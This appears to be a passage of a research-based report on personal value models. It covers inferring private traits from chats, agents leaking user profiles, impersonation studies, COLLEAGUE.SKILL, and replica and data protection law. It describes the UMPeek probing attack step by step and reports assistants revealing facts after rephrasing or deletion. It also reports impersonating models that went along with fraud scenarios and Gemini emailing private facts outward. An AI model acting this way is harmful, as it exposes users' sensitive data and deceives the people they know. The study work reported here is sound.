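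They would also try to identify the participants from each version. One test would use web search, scored against a list of real names that only the study team holds. A second would simulate an acquaintance trying to identify a participant. A friend or colleague would write down a few facts about the participant, such as their age, job and number of children, and a model would use these to try to pick out the right interview from the full set. Participants would have to agree to both tests, because the searches would send their details to outside companies. If about 3% of participants are identifiable by web search before any defence is applied, the study could show whether a defence protects most of those people, but it would be hard to tell which of two good defences works better.

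In the Stanford results, accuracy ranged from 60.4% with demographics alone to 69.4% with the full interview. If a rewritten interview that resists both tests still scored around 68%, a builder would have little reason to keep the original and could delete it. If the score fell to 62%, anonymised interviews would be hardly better than a demographic profile, and a builder who wanted an accurate model would have to keep material that can be traced to a person and protect it by other means.

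## What a model reveals that the person never said

Anonymisation can't protect people whose identity the builder already knows, such as an employer's staff or a chatbot company's users. The builder can still use a model to infer things about them that they never mentioned, which is called attribute inference.

Suppose a new employee sends three messages before a team trip. She asks whether the hotel has a quiet room she could use after lunch, whether the restaurant cooks with wine, and whether the shared dishes could be free of pork. She never mentions religion, and each request could have another explanation. Assume that 5% of the staff are Muslim, and that Muslim colleagues are 5 times as likely as others to ask for the room, 30 times as likely to ask about wine and 20 times as likely to ask about pork. If the requests are independent, the odds that she is Muslim are

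$$\frac{5}{95}\times 5\times 30\times 20\approx 158$$

to 1, or over 99%. The probability was 21% after the first message and 89% after the second. The true figure would be lower, because the requests aren't really independent. A Seventh-day Adventist, for instance, may avoid both alcohol and pork.

*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists similar clues for ten sensitive traits. It cites an early study from 2013, in which Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel showed that Facebook likes predict private traits. Such methods needed data on many people whose traits were already known. A language model has learned many of these associations from its training text, so anyone can ask it to infer a person's traits. According to *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), Robin Staab and colleagues found in 2023 that language models inferred personal attributes from ordinary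 text almost as well as people did and far more cheaply.

A model can also infer people's political leaning from what they write about other subjects. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, studied 3,511 members of a debating site who had declared a party, and about 2,000 Reddit users who were popular in a partisan forum. GPT-4o read their posts on subjects other than politics, guessed each author's party and rated its own confidence. Using only the most confident guesses about each person, it scored 0.69 on the debating site and 0.80 on Reddit, where random guessing would score about 0.5. Posts about religion revealed more than posts about music or fashion. The Reddit score probably overstates the risk for moderate voters, because the researchers chose users whom fellow partisans had upvoted. But GPT-4o is several generations old,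 and newer models may infer more.

A personal value model is built to make such deductions. The Stanford models infer an attribute whenever they predict a survey answer that a participant didn't give in the interview. A builder can make the model refuse certain questions, but making it better at predicting unstated views also makes it better at exposing them.

### Values from a month of small talk

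Yun and colleagues tested how much a builder could learn from casual chat. Twenty people, all in their twenties, texted a chatbot called Day, which had instructions to talk like a good friend but none about values. They sent an average of 159 messages over 24 days. A language model then sorted each person's chats into a map of topics. The model also predicted each person's answers to a 57-item questionnaire on 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and security. Participants completed the same questionnaire themselves.

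On a six-point scale, the model matched the person's answer 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. Random guesses would match 17% of the time and come within one point a third to a half of the time. Some of the model's advantage over guessing may come from knowing how young people usually answer, so the chats probably revealed less than the scores suggest. When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 preferred the one based on their own answers and five preferred the model's. One of the five realised she had misread some of the survey questions.

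Participants rated the topic map's accuracy 3.95 out of 5. Several enjoyed seeing themselves from outside, but one said the depth of the map made her feel "exposed", and another said that behind the friendly conversation "Day was taking notes". Fourteen of the 20 did not feel uneasy about the analysis itself, but 17 worried about companies using the technology to build value profiles. The sample was small and came partly from the researchers' own networks, so these proportions are only a rough guide.

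Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, used software to draw inferences about 18 regular ChatGPT users from their real chat histories. The users judged 215 of these inferences and rated 77% as accurate. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with a questionnaire, because people readily accept plausible descriptions of themselves. The average comfort rating was 4 out of 5, though people who dread such analysis would be unlikely to volunteer their chat history. Even so, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference, and average comfort fell to 1.7 for inferences that were both intrusive and surprising. One woman said, "Oh, my God, it knows," when she saw that the software had inferred she might be socially isolated.

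### Questioning the model in place of the person

People can refuse a question, change the subject or lie, but a model built to answer as a particular person will usually produce an answer. A stranger can ask it things that would end a conversation with that person, such as whether she has thought about leaving her husband.

Nobody seems to have tested this directly by letting strangers question a finished model and then checking its answers with the person. Yun and colleagues come closest. They had a language model answer five questions as each participant. Two were about wealth and community. Participants had written the other three, such as "what does love mean to you", to vet new friends. Participants then rated how much each answer sounded like them, from 1 to 6, without knowing how the researchers had produced it.

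| What the answers were based on | Average rating on personal questions |
|---|---|
| The person's chats | 4.8 |
| The person's 19 value scores | 4.6 |
| Random values | 3.7 |
| The opposite of the person | 2.3 |

The 3.7 for random values shows that people partly recognise themselves in any agreeable answer. Using the chats added about a point, and sometimes specific facts. One model got three of the four letters of a participant's personality type right, though she had never discussed it with Day. In an example printed with the study, the model infers that a user didn't vote from his complaints about being bored at work on election day and about a political brother. A stranger could ask the model for that conclusion without seeing the chats. The 19 scores did almost as well as the chats, so a builder who deletes the chats and keeps the scores still has a model that can answer personal questions.

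A builder can instruct the model to refuse intimate questions, but experience with chatbots suggests that people can often get around such instructions by rephrasing. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested whether commercial assistants would reveal facts that users had told them earlier. In one test, Copilot denied having the user's birth date when asked directly, then revealed it when the prompt was reworded. Direct questions, urgent demands, invented scenarios and ordinary tasks each brought out facts that the others missed. Limiting outsiders to a fixed set of questions, as Park and colleagues now do, is a stronger protection because they cannot rephrase the questions.

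### What an agent's choices give away

An outsider may learn about a person without questioning the model of them. An assistant that books travel or answers messages uses a stored profile of its user, and the profile influences what the assistant asks for. Huang and colleagues gave assistants the memories of ten invented users and added records that pointed to one sensitive trait at a time, such as diabetes, pregnancy, Judaism or debt. The assistants then replied to routine requests, such as a message about a conference hotel. A separate language model read only the reply and gave up to three guesses about the sender.

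When GPT-6.1 Sol was told not to overshare, it never named the trait, but the guesser still identified it in 25% of cases. The figure was 16% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 37% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. To get these figures, the researchers subtracted the correct guesses that the guesser made when the memory contained nothing sensitive. They generated five replies per case and counted a leak if any of them gave the trait away, so a single reply would leak it less often than these figures suggest.

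Much of the leakage came from assistants giving help that users hadn't requested. For a user with diabetes, an assistant might ask the work travel coordinator for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies. Huang and colleagues suggest that it could just ask whether the room has a fridge.

An outsider who chooses the questions can learn more. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, designed an attack called UMPeek for someone who deals with an agent but can't see its memory, as a landlord might when negotiating with a tenant's agent. They explain it with an example about diet:

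1. The attacker asks for a restaurant recommendation without mentioning diet. The agent suggests vegetarian places, so the attacker suspects that the user is vegetarian.
2. The attacker makes the same kind of request again, to see whether the choice was a coincidence.
3. The attacker asks for something different, such as catering for an event, and again leaves the diet open. Vegetarian catering supports the guess, while a meat-heavy menu contradicts it.
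4. The attacker keeps only the guesses that later choices support and none contradict, and picks each new request to settle whatever is still uncertain.

Li and colleagues ran their attack, UMPeek, on 16,323 test interactions with each of three memory systems, allowing up to 16 follow-up requests. They scored attacks from 0 to 1, combining how many of an attack's claims were correct with how much of the relevant information it recovered. UMPeek scored 0.62, and the best of seven existing attacks scored 0.10. On a smaller balanced sample, UMPeek scored 0.65, compared with 0.28 for a fixed list of about as many requests. The agent's first reply alone revealed almost nothing, so the attack works mainly by combining answers that each look harmless.

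The researchers also tested UMPeek on memory services from Google, Amazon and the company Mem0. With at most three requests per target, it scored 0.50 on average, compared with 0.18 for the best alternative. They used only 20 facts per service, all of which they knew the service had stored, so the results don't show how often an attack on an arbitrary user would succeed. The users were also invented, and real people's preferences are probably less consistent and harder to infer.

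Defences that check one reply at a time did badly. Against one of them, UMPeek still recovered about 65% as much after 16 follow-ups as it did from an undefended agent, and against another about 90% as much. A third defence compares each choice with the one the agent would have made without the profile, and withholds choices that reveal too much. It cut the score to 0.19, but no setting both stopped the leak and kept the agent as useful as before. This conflict is hard to avoid because the differences in choices that expose users are often the ones that make a personalised agent useful to them.

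### Profiles the person can't see

Some assistants have a memory page where users can check what has been stored about them. Jarin and colleagues tested how complete these pages are. They invented two people, gave each one 83 facts with deliberately unusual values, and worked the facts into ordinary conversations with five assistants. They never asked the assistants to remember anything. They then deleted the chat history and questioned the assistants about what remained. Finally, they deleted everything, waited 48 hours and asked again.

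| Assistant | Facts retained, of 83 | Shown on a memory page | Direct questions still answered after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 67 | 33 | 26.7% |
| Replika | 49 | 32 | 13.4% |
| Copilot | 33 | 0 | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 28 | 0 | 0.0% |
| Claude | 26 | 21 | 0.6% |

Gemini also revealed a few facts after deletion when the researchers used trickier prompts. The lowest figures could include lucky guesses, but ChatGPT still produced a medical history and an account of one persona's coming out. In a separate test, Gemini had its memory switched on and could send emails. Its messages to an outside recipient included 59 of the 83 facts at least once, among them a home address and a miscarriage.

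The user had stated these facts. Jarin and colleagues didn't test conclusions that the assistants had drawn, but those would probably be no easier to find or delete. A user also wouldn't know which conclusions to ask about.

People who have never used an assistant are in a worse position. Lee and colleagues needed only public posts to guess someone's party, and a colleague with access to a team's messages has enough to build a persona skill. Friends and relatives can supply material too. Yun and colleagues mention a participant who discussed her mother's politics with Day and another who described his roommate's habits, and point out that such chats create value profiles of people who never agreed to take part. Nobody appears to have measured how accurate these second-hand profiles are. They are probably less accurate than first-hand ones because they rest on one person's view of another,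 and a daughter angry with her mother may describe her unfairly.

UMPeek suggests one way to detect a secret model. A customer could send a company's agent a series of ordinary requests and check whether its choices fit a profile of the customer. This works only if the agent uses the profile when dealing with that customer. If an employer privately consults a model before deciding on a promotion, the employee has nothing to test, so only a right to be told about the model would help.

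### When the inference is wrong

Different traits often produce the same clues. In Huang and colleagues' examples, a request for a seat near the toilet can point to pregnancy or to irritable bowel syndrome. A manager who wrongly concludes that an employee is pregnant may still pass her over for promotion. To correct the mistake, she might have to reveal the illness she was keeping private.

An inference that someone has a trait is especially likely to be wrong when the trait is rare. Suppose 100 of a company's 10,000 employees have a certain illness, and a model correctly classifies 90% of those who have it and 90% of those who don't. It flags 90 people who are ill and 990 who aren't, so only about 8% of those it flags are ill.

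Of the 215 inferences that Monteiro and colleagues showed to users, 22 were inaccurate and uncomfortable, and 15 were accurate and uncomfortable. Some errors arose because the software treated everything in a chat as a fact about the user. One participant pasted in a job advertisement, and the software treated a detail in it as true of the applicant. Another asked for ideas for an acting class, and the software recorded acting as an interest. When people share an account, one person's details can also end up in another's profile.

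The model in the study by Yun and colleagues sometimes treated silence on a subject as indifference to it. One participant rated himself 5 out of 6 for caring about national security, but the model gave him 2 because the subject had never come up. The model also scored a participant low on valuing wealth, partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab.

After reading the model's reasons for the security score, the first of these participants seemed to change his mind and said, "Wait, this one is really true." The model may have noticed something he had missed, or he may simply have found its explanation persuasive. That second possibility makes it harder to rely on people to correct their own models. Builders should therefore ask people for their own answer before showing them the model's inference.

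### Whether disclosure amounts to consent

People can reasonably be said to have accepted what a model deduces from their chatbot messages or interviews only if they can foresee those deductions. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can, using 240 American adults. Participants read short texts, each of which allowed a language model to infer one of eight attributes, such as age, income or occupation. They identified the right attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. Frequent chatbot users did no better than others.

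Occupation was the hardest to foresee, at 21%. One text included the line "folks respected me driving them around more", and the model inferred that the writer was a taxi driver. The texts were synthetic, and people may be better at judging their own words. But participants were also knowingly looking for inferences, unlike someone chatting after work.

After learning what the model could infer, participants rewrote the texts to prevent it, but succeeded only 28% of the time. ChatGPT succeeded 50% of the time with the same instructions. Most people paraphrased, which often left the clue in place. For example, one participant changed the taxi driver's text to say that he "gave them rides". Making the details vaguer worked better. So advice to think before typing won't protect people much, and withdrawing one remark may not help if several others point to the same conclusion.

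Monteiro and colleagues argue that people who type a prompt haven't agreed to have it turned into a lasting claim about them. All but one of their 18 participants found at least one accurate inference that they thought the system had no need to make. Participants' comfort also depended on who would receive an inference. It averaged 3.8 out of 5 when the AI company used the inference to improve later conversations, 2.6 when advertisers used it and 2.3 when outside tools acted on it. These differences support Bonagiri and colleagues' case for separate permissions.

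Monteiro and colleagues would also let users accept or reject each new inference before the system uses it. That gives people something concrete to judge, but reviewing every inference would be a lot of work. A month of chats with Day produced about 110 topics per person, each of which could support several inferences. A value model can also generate new inferences whenever somebody asks it a new question, so no list would be complete.

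Asking for consent in two stages would be more practical. The person would first agree to let the builder make a private model. The builder would then show them some of the model's answers to questions they had never answered, including sensitive ones, and ask who may use the model and for what. A sample can't show everything a stranger might later get from the model, so the person should also be able to name subjects it must not answer questions about.

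## Whether a model can pass for the person

A personal value model can harm someone if other people take its words for her own. An employer can also harm an employee by privately consulting a model of her, but that harm doesn't depend on fooling anybody. Unlike a voice clone or a deepfake video, a personal value model copies a person's judgement: what she would decide, how she would phrase it and which concerns she would put first.

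Imitated judgement is harder to detect than a fake video. A video shows an event that either happened or didn't, so an investigator can look for faults in the picture or find out where the person was that day. A message saying that an engineer would delay a product launch is ordinary typed text with nothing comparable to examine, and it may even be what she would have said. Someone could ask her, but people use these models mostly when the person is absent or too busy to answer. Most replica laws also define a replica by its voice or appearance, so they don't cover text that copies only someone's judgement.

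### When the judges know the person

*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) had 114 judges chat for three minutes at a time with either someone they knew or an AI system imitating that person. Twelve people supplied their message histories for the imitations. The judges knew that some partners were AI systems, and after each chat they said whether they thought they had talked to the person or an AI system.

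The best system passed as human in 44.4% of its chats. The real people passed in only 70.5% of theirs, so judges often mistook someone they knew for a machine. The best system was a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the messages of the person it imitated and given a searchable memory of that person's life. Larger commercial models that had the memory and a sample chat, but no fine-tuning, passed less often (25.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5.4% for GPT-4o), mostly because they sounded too polished and enthusiastic. When fine-tuned on just 500 examples, the small model matched Claude's pass rate, and the computing cost less than $5.

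Judges who often texted the target were better at spotting the imitation, while friends and siblings who rarely texted the target struggled. Questions about current events or the target's present location worked well because these models couldn't look anything up. A current assistant with web search could describe last night's match, so these questions are now a less reliable test. All of the models also eventually went along with scenarios that used the impersonation for fraud, such as inventing an emergency to get money from a relative.

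*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared friends and strangers as judges of generated answers. A volunteer contributed ten years of private messages and answered 60 questions, half of them small talk and half about opinions. Judges then ranked each real answer against five generated ones. Seven people who had been the volunteer's friends for at least three years ranked the real answers first most often. Five strangers who had seen only a basic profile preferred one model's answers to the real ones. The study is tiny, with one volunteer and 12 judges, but the result makes sense because a stranger can only judge whether an answer suits the profile.

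Fine-tuning captured the volunteer's tone and brevity, while searching old messages worked better for opinions. Asked whether big cities or smaller ones appealed more, the volunteer chose big cities, but the fine-tuned model replied that it was a tough one and both had their appeal. Models that combined the two techniques did best with friends.

In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) had a judge pick the real person from two chat partners, one of whom was an impersonator. The study began with 30 rounds among groups of three people who knew each other well. In each round, one friend imitated another while they discussed a task, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper roof. Judges picked the right friend in 17 rounds, hardly better than chance. Those who chose wrongly were 72% confident on average.

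The researchers then built an impersonator of their lead author. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro his personality scores, notes on his writing style, a 2,400-word autobiography and access to an archive of 434,085 messages. The judges were 20 friends who had known him for 2 to 13 years and didn't know that an AI was playing. They chose the AI over a friend imitating him in 7 of 10 rounds, and over the lead author in 7 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance, so the results don't establish that the AI imitates him better than his friends do, or that he is more convincing than the AI. In the rounds against the AI, he also had to handle two chats at once, which may have made him less recognisable. Still, when the researchers asked the judges directly afterwards, only 6 of the 20 said they had suspected an AI.

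The friends' reasons are more informative than the scores. The AI overused emojis, and it wrote "let's gooooo" early in a conversation, but the author tends to write it at the end. One friend insulted the AI and got no reaction, although the author "would've pushed back". The AI's instructions were to stay on topic, which may have made it less likely to argue.

In the rounds between humans, most groups recognised each other by word choice, typing habits, diligence and sociability, and rarely by values or preferences. A model that types like the person can therefore pass with the wrong values, and friends can't be relied on to notice when it misrepresents her views. A high pass rate also wouldn't show that a model can predict her decisions.

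The language models in all three studies are several generations old, so current systems would probably pass more often.

### Larger tests without acquaintances

*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 5,687 tasks drawn from Chinese microblogs, Telegram chats and eight novels. Each model read a person's or character's earlier words, then either picked their real reply from four options or wrote its own. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at picking replies, scoring 53.9% on microblogs, 84.4% on Telegram and 90.2% on the novels, compared with 25% for guessing.

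The wrong options probably explain much of this spread. They were other users' replies for the microblogs, but language models wrote them for the other two sources, so a model could do well there just by spotting the human-written sentence. The model may also have read the novels in training. The microblog score is therefore the best guide to whether a model can recognise an individual.

Writing a reply was harder. GPT-5 did best, but its replies averaged only 2.13 out of 5 for similarity to the real ones, as scored by GPT-5 itself. Models were better at matching vocabulary and opinions than at matching tone or recalling personal facts. On 50 microblog tasks, GPT-5 was right 30 times, while the majority vote of three human annotators, who were strangers to the people who wrote the posts, was right 33 times.

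AntiSkillBench, which Xiang and colleagues released in August 2026, tests persona skills. Its 50 users are simulated, so nobody could know them. A language model wrote 50 questions for each user, covering everyday help, tool design and maths, and expanded each into a three-turn dialogue. This produced 7,500 user turns. The researchers turned the dialogues into skills in three ways:

- Direct distillation writes the skill from the dialogues in one step.
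- Three-stage distillation extracts the user's traits, turns them into rules for particular situations, and then writes the skill.
- Colleague distillation, adapted from COLLEAGUE.SKILL, analyses the user's style, decisions and relationships before building the skill.

They measured how many of the user's traits appeared in the skill, and how often an agent using it answered questions about the user correctly. A third measure, VocabGain, checks whether the agent writes like the user:

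$$\text{VocabGain}=\frac{r_{\text{skill}}-r_{\text{none}}}{r_{\text{profile}}-r_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $r$ is the share of the user's typical expressions that appear in an agent's text. Suppose an agent with the skill uses 45% of these expressions, one with no information about the user uses 10%, and one with the user's full profile uses 50%. The skill then closes 35 of the 40 percentage points between no information and the full profile, which gives a VocabGain of 87.5%.

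The table gives the results for GPT 5.4. The last two columns show VocabGain after two defences. One rewrites the user's messages in neutral language before the assistant sees them, and the other adds false personal details after each dialogue.

| Distillation method | Traits in the skill | Questions answered correctly | VocabGain | After neutral rewriting | After false details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
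| Three-stage | 66.2% | 56.0% | 31.3% | 9.7% | 35.1% |
| Direct | 63.6% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Colleague | 55.2% | 50.2% | 19.4% | 14.4% | 20.9% |

Communication style transferred best. With three-stage distillation, VocabGain was 87.7% for communication but 17.6% for personality. Neutral rewriting hid much of a person's style but did little to hide their personality. With direct distillation, rewriting cut VocabGain for communication from 87.3% to 6.5%, while the share of personality traits in the skill fell only from 75.7% to 70.0%.

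The other two defences plant a watermark in the dialogues, either during the conversation or afterwards. For example, the user might add a short mood tag whenever they ask the assistant to check a number. If an agent later does the same, the user has evidence that somebody copied them. Agents built by three-stage distillation showed the planted habit in up to 82.6% of tests. Agents built by colleague distillation never showed it, so this watermark would not help an employee whose firm used that method.

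These figures probably overstate the risk to real people. The language model that wrote the questions was instructed to make their topics and phrasing reflect the user's profile, and real requests for help with a spreadsheet reveal less. VocabGain also compares one AI agent with another, so even a score of 100% wouldn't mean that an agent would fool the user's friends.

| Study | Who was imitated | Who or what judged | Did the judges know the person? |
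|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 12 real people | 114 people | Yes |
| Guo and colleagues | One volunteer | 7 friends and 5 strangers | Only the friends |
| Wellyanto and colleagues | The lead author | 20 friends | Yes |
| Du and colleagues | Online users and fictional characters | Real replies and GPT-5 | No |
| Xiang and colleagues | 50 simulated users | GPT 5.4 and automatic word matching | No |

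### Distilling a co-worker

Zhou Tianyi, the 24-year-old engineer who developed COLLEAGUE.SKILL, told a Chinese news outlet that it began on a whim and took under four hours to build, according to the South China Morning Post. Zhou wanted to turn work messages and documents into reusable skills that would save people from repetitive work. By late May 2026, about 18,500 GitHub users had starred the project, a sign of interest that doesn't show how many people used it.

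Some employers are already making AI copies of their staff. *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* (Hou, 2026) describes a gaming media company in Shandong, China, that used an AI model of a man who had resigned to answer questions. It introduced itself to his former co-workers as "the digital avatar of former employee (XX)". Caixin Global (2026) reports that companies want workers to turn their intuition and experience into prompts and workflows so the work can continue after they leave. For many workers, training an AI replacement has become an unspoken part of the job. One intern at a Chinese technology company, hired to write animation scripts, found that her real task was teaching an AI to write with a human feel, which was often slower than writing the scripts herself.

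An employer has a reasonable claim to some of this knowledge. A departing engineer would normally write handover notes, and a list of checks to run before approving code is much the same. COLLEAGUE.SKILL keeps work rules and personality in separate files. Zhou and colleagues describe a reviewer who checks authentication and the exposure of sensitive data before less urgent matters. A team can use those rules without copying the reviewer's tone or habits. An employer that wants continuity therefore rarely needs the personality file, and an employee should be able to refuse to provide it while still handing over the work.

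Before consenting to the work file, an employee needs to know whether the firm will keep using it after they leave, whether it will carry their name and who will answer for its mistakes. If a skill approves faulty code under a former engineer's name, her old team may blame her for a decision she never saw. An employee who needs a good reference may also find it hard to refuse.

The people who remain can also correct the skill, and Zhou and colleagues warn that corrections can build in the editor's bias. A manager tired of an engineer's objections could teach her skill to stop objecting, then use it to lend her authority to decisions she would have opposed. Misquotation is another risk. The program *mimeo* checks longer quotations against the original text and drops those that don't match, but the published description of COLLEAGUE.SKILL doesn't mention such a check.

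Zhou and colleagues leave open whether a skill would catch the same problems in a piece of work as the expert it came from. A firm could find out by giving the expert and the skill the same new cases before she leaves. Until it has done so, the firm doesn't know enough to present the skill as her avatar.

The expert's consent also doesn't cover the people she wrote to. The archive used in the Personal Imitation Game contained conversations with 2,949 people who hadn't explicitly agreed to its use. The researchers removed names, filtered out sensitive conversations by hand and destroyed the processed data at the end. Shi and colleagues went further and left out messages from anyone who hadn't consented, so such a system can be built with permission from both sides.

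Commercial assistants are making it easier to build a model of someone without their permission. In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple messages. According to Wellyanto and colleagues, the other people in those conversations get no notice and can't opt out. They suggest putting consent controls in the messaging service, which can notify both people and let either refuse. That would work for future chats, but many of the people in a ten-year-old archive would be hard to reach.

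### What the law on digital replicas covers

Suppose a company uses an engineer's messages to build a text-only model that decides as she would, without using her name, voice or face. None of the main laws and proposals on digital replicas would cover the model.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, covers simulated voices as well as real ones. It also lets people sue those who distribute software made mainly to produce someone's voice or likeness without permission. In the act, "voice" means a sound that people can identify as a particular person's and "likeness" means an image, so a written argument in the engineer's style is neither. She would have a much better case if the company used her name to advertise the model, because the act also protects names.

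California's AB 2602, in force since January 2025, comes closest to the situation at work. It applies to contracts for personal or professional services, so it isn't limited to actors. It makes a clause unenforceable if three things are true:

- The clause allows a digital replica to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
- It doesn't describe the intended uses in reasonably specific terms.
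- Neither a lawyer nor a union represented the person in the negotiations.

This rule covers only digital replicas, which the law defines as highly realistic representations of someone's voice or visual likeness. It therefore doesn't apply to a text-only model of an engineer, even though a vague clause letting her employer replace her with that model seems to be the kind of clause the rule is for.

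The NO FAKES Act, which members of Congress reintroduced in April 2025, would create a similar right across the United States. People could license a replica for up to ten years at a time but couldn't sell the right itself during their lifetime, which would prevent the permanent sale of oneself that worries critics of ownership. The bill too covers only voice and visual likeness. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

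In 2025, Denmark's government proposed amending the country's copyright law to stop people from publishing realistic digital imitations of someone without that person's consent. The change was planned to take effect on 31 March 2026, but published accounts conflict on whether it is in force, so it is safest to treat it as a proposal. Its status makes no difference to an engineer building a model of someone's values, because the text protects physical characteristics such as a face or voice.

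| Law or proposal | Status | What it protects | Unnamed text-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | In force | Name, photograph, voice and likeness | Not covered |
| California, AB 2602 | In force | People whose contracts allow voice or visual replicas | Not covered |
| United States, NO FAKES Act | Proposal | Voice and visual likeness | Not covered |
| Denmark, copyright amendment | Accounts conflict | Physical characteristics | Not covered |

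The proposed UK bill on digital twins is an exception, because its provisional definition includes values and preferences.

Other laws leave a similar gap. California makes it a crime to credibly impersonate a real person online in order to harm or defraud someone, and this can apply to text. It would cover a fraudster who posed as the engineer in messages to her mother, but not an employer who openly labelled its model as software. Copyright protects the wording of the engineer's messages but not her style or her way of weighing risks, and an employer often owns the copyright in what its staff write at work.

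There are good reasons not to give people a general right over their judgement. Junior engineers learn by imitating senior ones, and biographers and satirists imitate their subjects. A law that treated a recognisable way of thinking as private property would threaten all these kinds of imitation. It would also be hard to enforce. Wellyanto and colleagues propose a takedown procedure for unauthorised clones, modelled on the one for copyright, but an engineer would have to find an unnamed clone of herself before she could report it, and then prove that its judgement came from her messages and not from another engineer with similar views.

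Extending California's contract rule to text-only models would avoid most of these problems. The employer would have to describe what the model may do, and a vague clause would be unenforceable unless a lawyer or union had represented the employee. The employee wouldn't need to prove that the model resembled her, because the contract would specify whose messages the employer may use. The rule wouldn't help when a stranger builds the model, or when an employer builds one without mentioning it in the contract.

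## What data protection law covers

Unlike the laws on digital replicas, the GDPR can cover a text-only model of someone's judgement, because it applies to personal data in any form. Its requirements depend on what the builder does with that data.

Ilse is a 52-year-old bus driver in Ghent. A Belgian market research company pays her for a two-hour interview, in which she talks about her union, her back operation, leaving the Catholic Church and her mother's dementia. She never says how she votes. The company replaces her name with a code, builds a model that answers as her and asks it about politics and pensions. It then sells the transcript and the model's answers to an insurer.

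### The interview

The transcript is personal data because the company knows whose it is. Replacing the person's name with a code doesn't change that as long as the company keeps a list matching codes to names.

The EU's highest court has rejected an argument similar to one the company might make, that Ilse's view on inheritance tax is information about tax and not about her. The case, *EDPS v SRB*, arose after the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should be compensated. The agency replaced their names with alphanumeric codes, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *CJEU ruling knock-on for subject-access requests*, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that nobody had told them.

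The Court of Justice of the EU (2025), in *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data*, held that the regulator did not need to examine the comments' content, purpose or effects before deciding that they related to the people who wrote them, because a person's opinions are "necessarily closely linked to that person". A lower court had required that examination. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the Court interprets the same terms in the same way under the GDPR, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *Rethinking Personal Data*. The ruling matters a great deal for personal value models because opinions make up much of their source material.

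The company needs a lawful basis for using the interview, which here would be Ilse's consent. Her remarks about health, religion and her union are special category data, which the company may use only if an additional exception applies, most obviously explicit consent. It needs this exception even though most of the interview was about buses. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court held that when sensitive and ordinary data are collected together and can't be separated at the time, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the stricter rule. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, repeats this in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), its main guidance on AI models. An open-ended interview is a good example of such a set, because nobody knows beforehand what the person will mention.

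Ilse's consent doesn't cover her mother. Her mother's dementia is sensitive information about a second identifiable person, and no exception clearly allows a commercial company to use it without asking her mother. The safest course is to delete the passage before building the model. Doing the same for every relative's illness, faith and politics would remove a good deal from most life stories.

The company must also tell Ilse at the interview who will receive her data. In the Banco Popular case, the Court held that this duty applies from the moment of collection and depends on whether the organisation collecting the data, rather than the recipient, can identify the person.

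### Building a model without asking

Suppose Ilse's employer builds a model of her from her work messages, to predict whether she would join a strike. Her consent would probably be invalid even if the employer asked for it, because an employee can't easily refuse. The employer would therefore rely on *legitimate interests*, a lawful basis that doesn't require consent. The EDPB sets out a test in three steps:

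1. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Keeping buses running during a strike would probably qualify.
2. The use of personal data must be necessary, which it isn't if something less intrusive would work. The employer could ask the union how many drivers it expects to strike.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the employer's interest. Regulators consider what those people could reasonably expect, and few drivers expect a message about a shift swap to become part of a model of their loyalties.

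The employer would probably fail the second step. Even if it passed all three, it would need an exception for special category data, because the model predicts something closely tied to union membership.

A streaming service that models its customers' taste in films has a much better case under the legitimate interests test. People expect recommendations, and the service doesn't need customers' messages to make them. The test therefore permits some modelling that Onwurah would allow only with explicit consent.

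### The model itself

Whether a model is itself personal data depends on how the company built it.

| How the company uses Ilse's interview | Is the result personal data? |
|---|---|
| It puts the transcript in a prompt | The transcript is, but the language model is unchanged |
| It distils the transcript into a skill file | Yes, because the file describes her in readable text |
| It trains a model to answer as her | Yes, on the EDPB's reasoning |
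| It trains a model on hundreds of people to predict others | It depends on what someone could get out of the model |

The EDPB's opinion covers only the last two cases, because it is limited to models trained on personal data. It concludes that a model can never count as anonymous if it was designed to provide information about the people in its training data, rather than to draw conclusions about other people, as many models are. One of its examples is a model trained on recordings of somebody's voice to mimic it. A model trained to reproduce Ilse's opinions isn't among the examples, but it is hard to see why her opinions should get less protection than her voice, especially after the Banco Popular ruling.

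The model trained on hundreds of people's answers is harder to classify, because a participant's answers may survive in the weights. The EDPB asks whether somebody could extract them directly or obtain them by asking the model questions. For the model to count as anonymous, both risks must be "insignificant", taking into account every method that the company or anybody else is reasonably likely to use. The company has to supply evidence, and regulators decide case by case.

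Hamburg's data protection authority, by contrast, concluded in July 2024 that large language models don't store personal data, according to the IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*. On that view, Ilse could demand the deletion of her transcript but not any change to the weights. The EDPB's opinion came later and carries more authority, though it doesn't bind the courts.

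### The predictions

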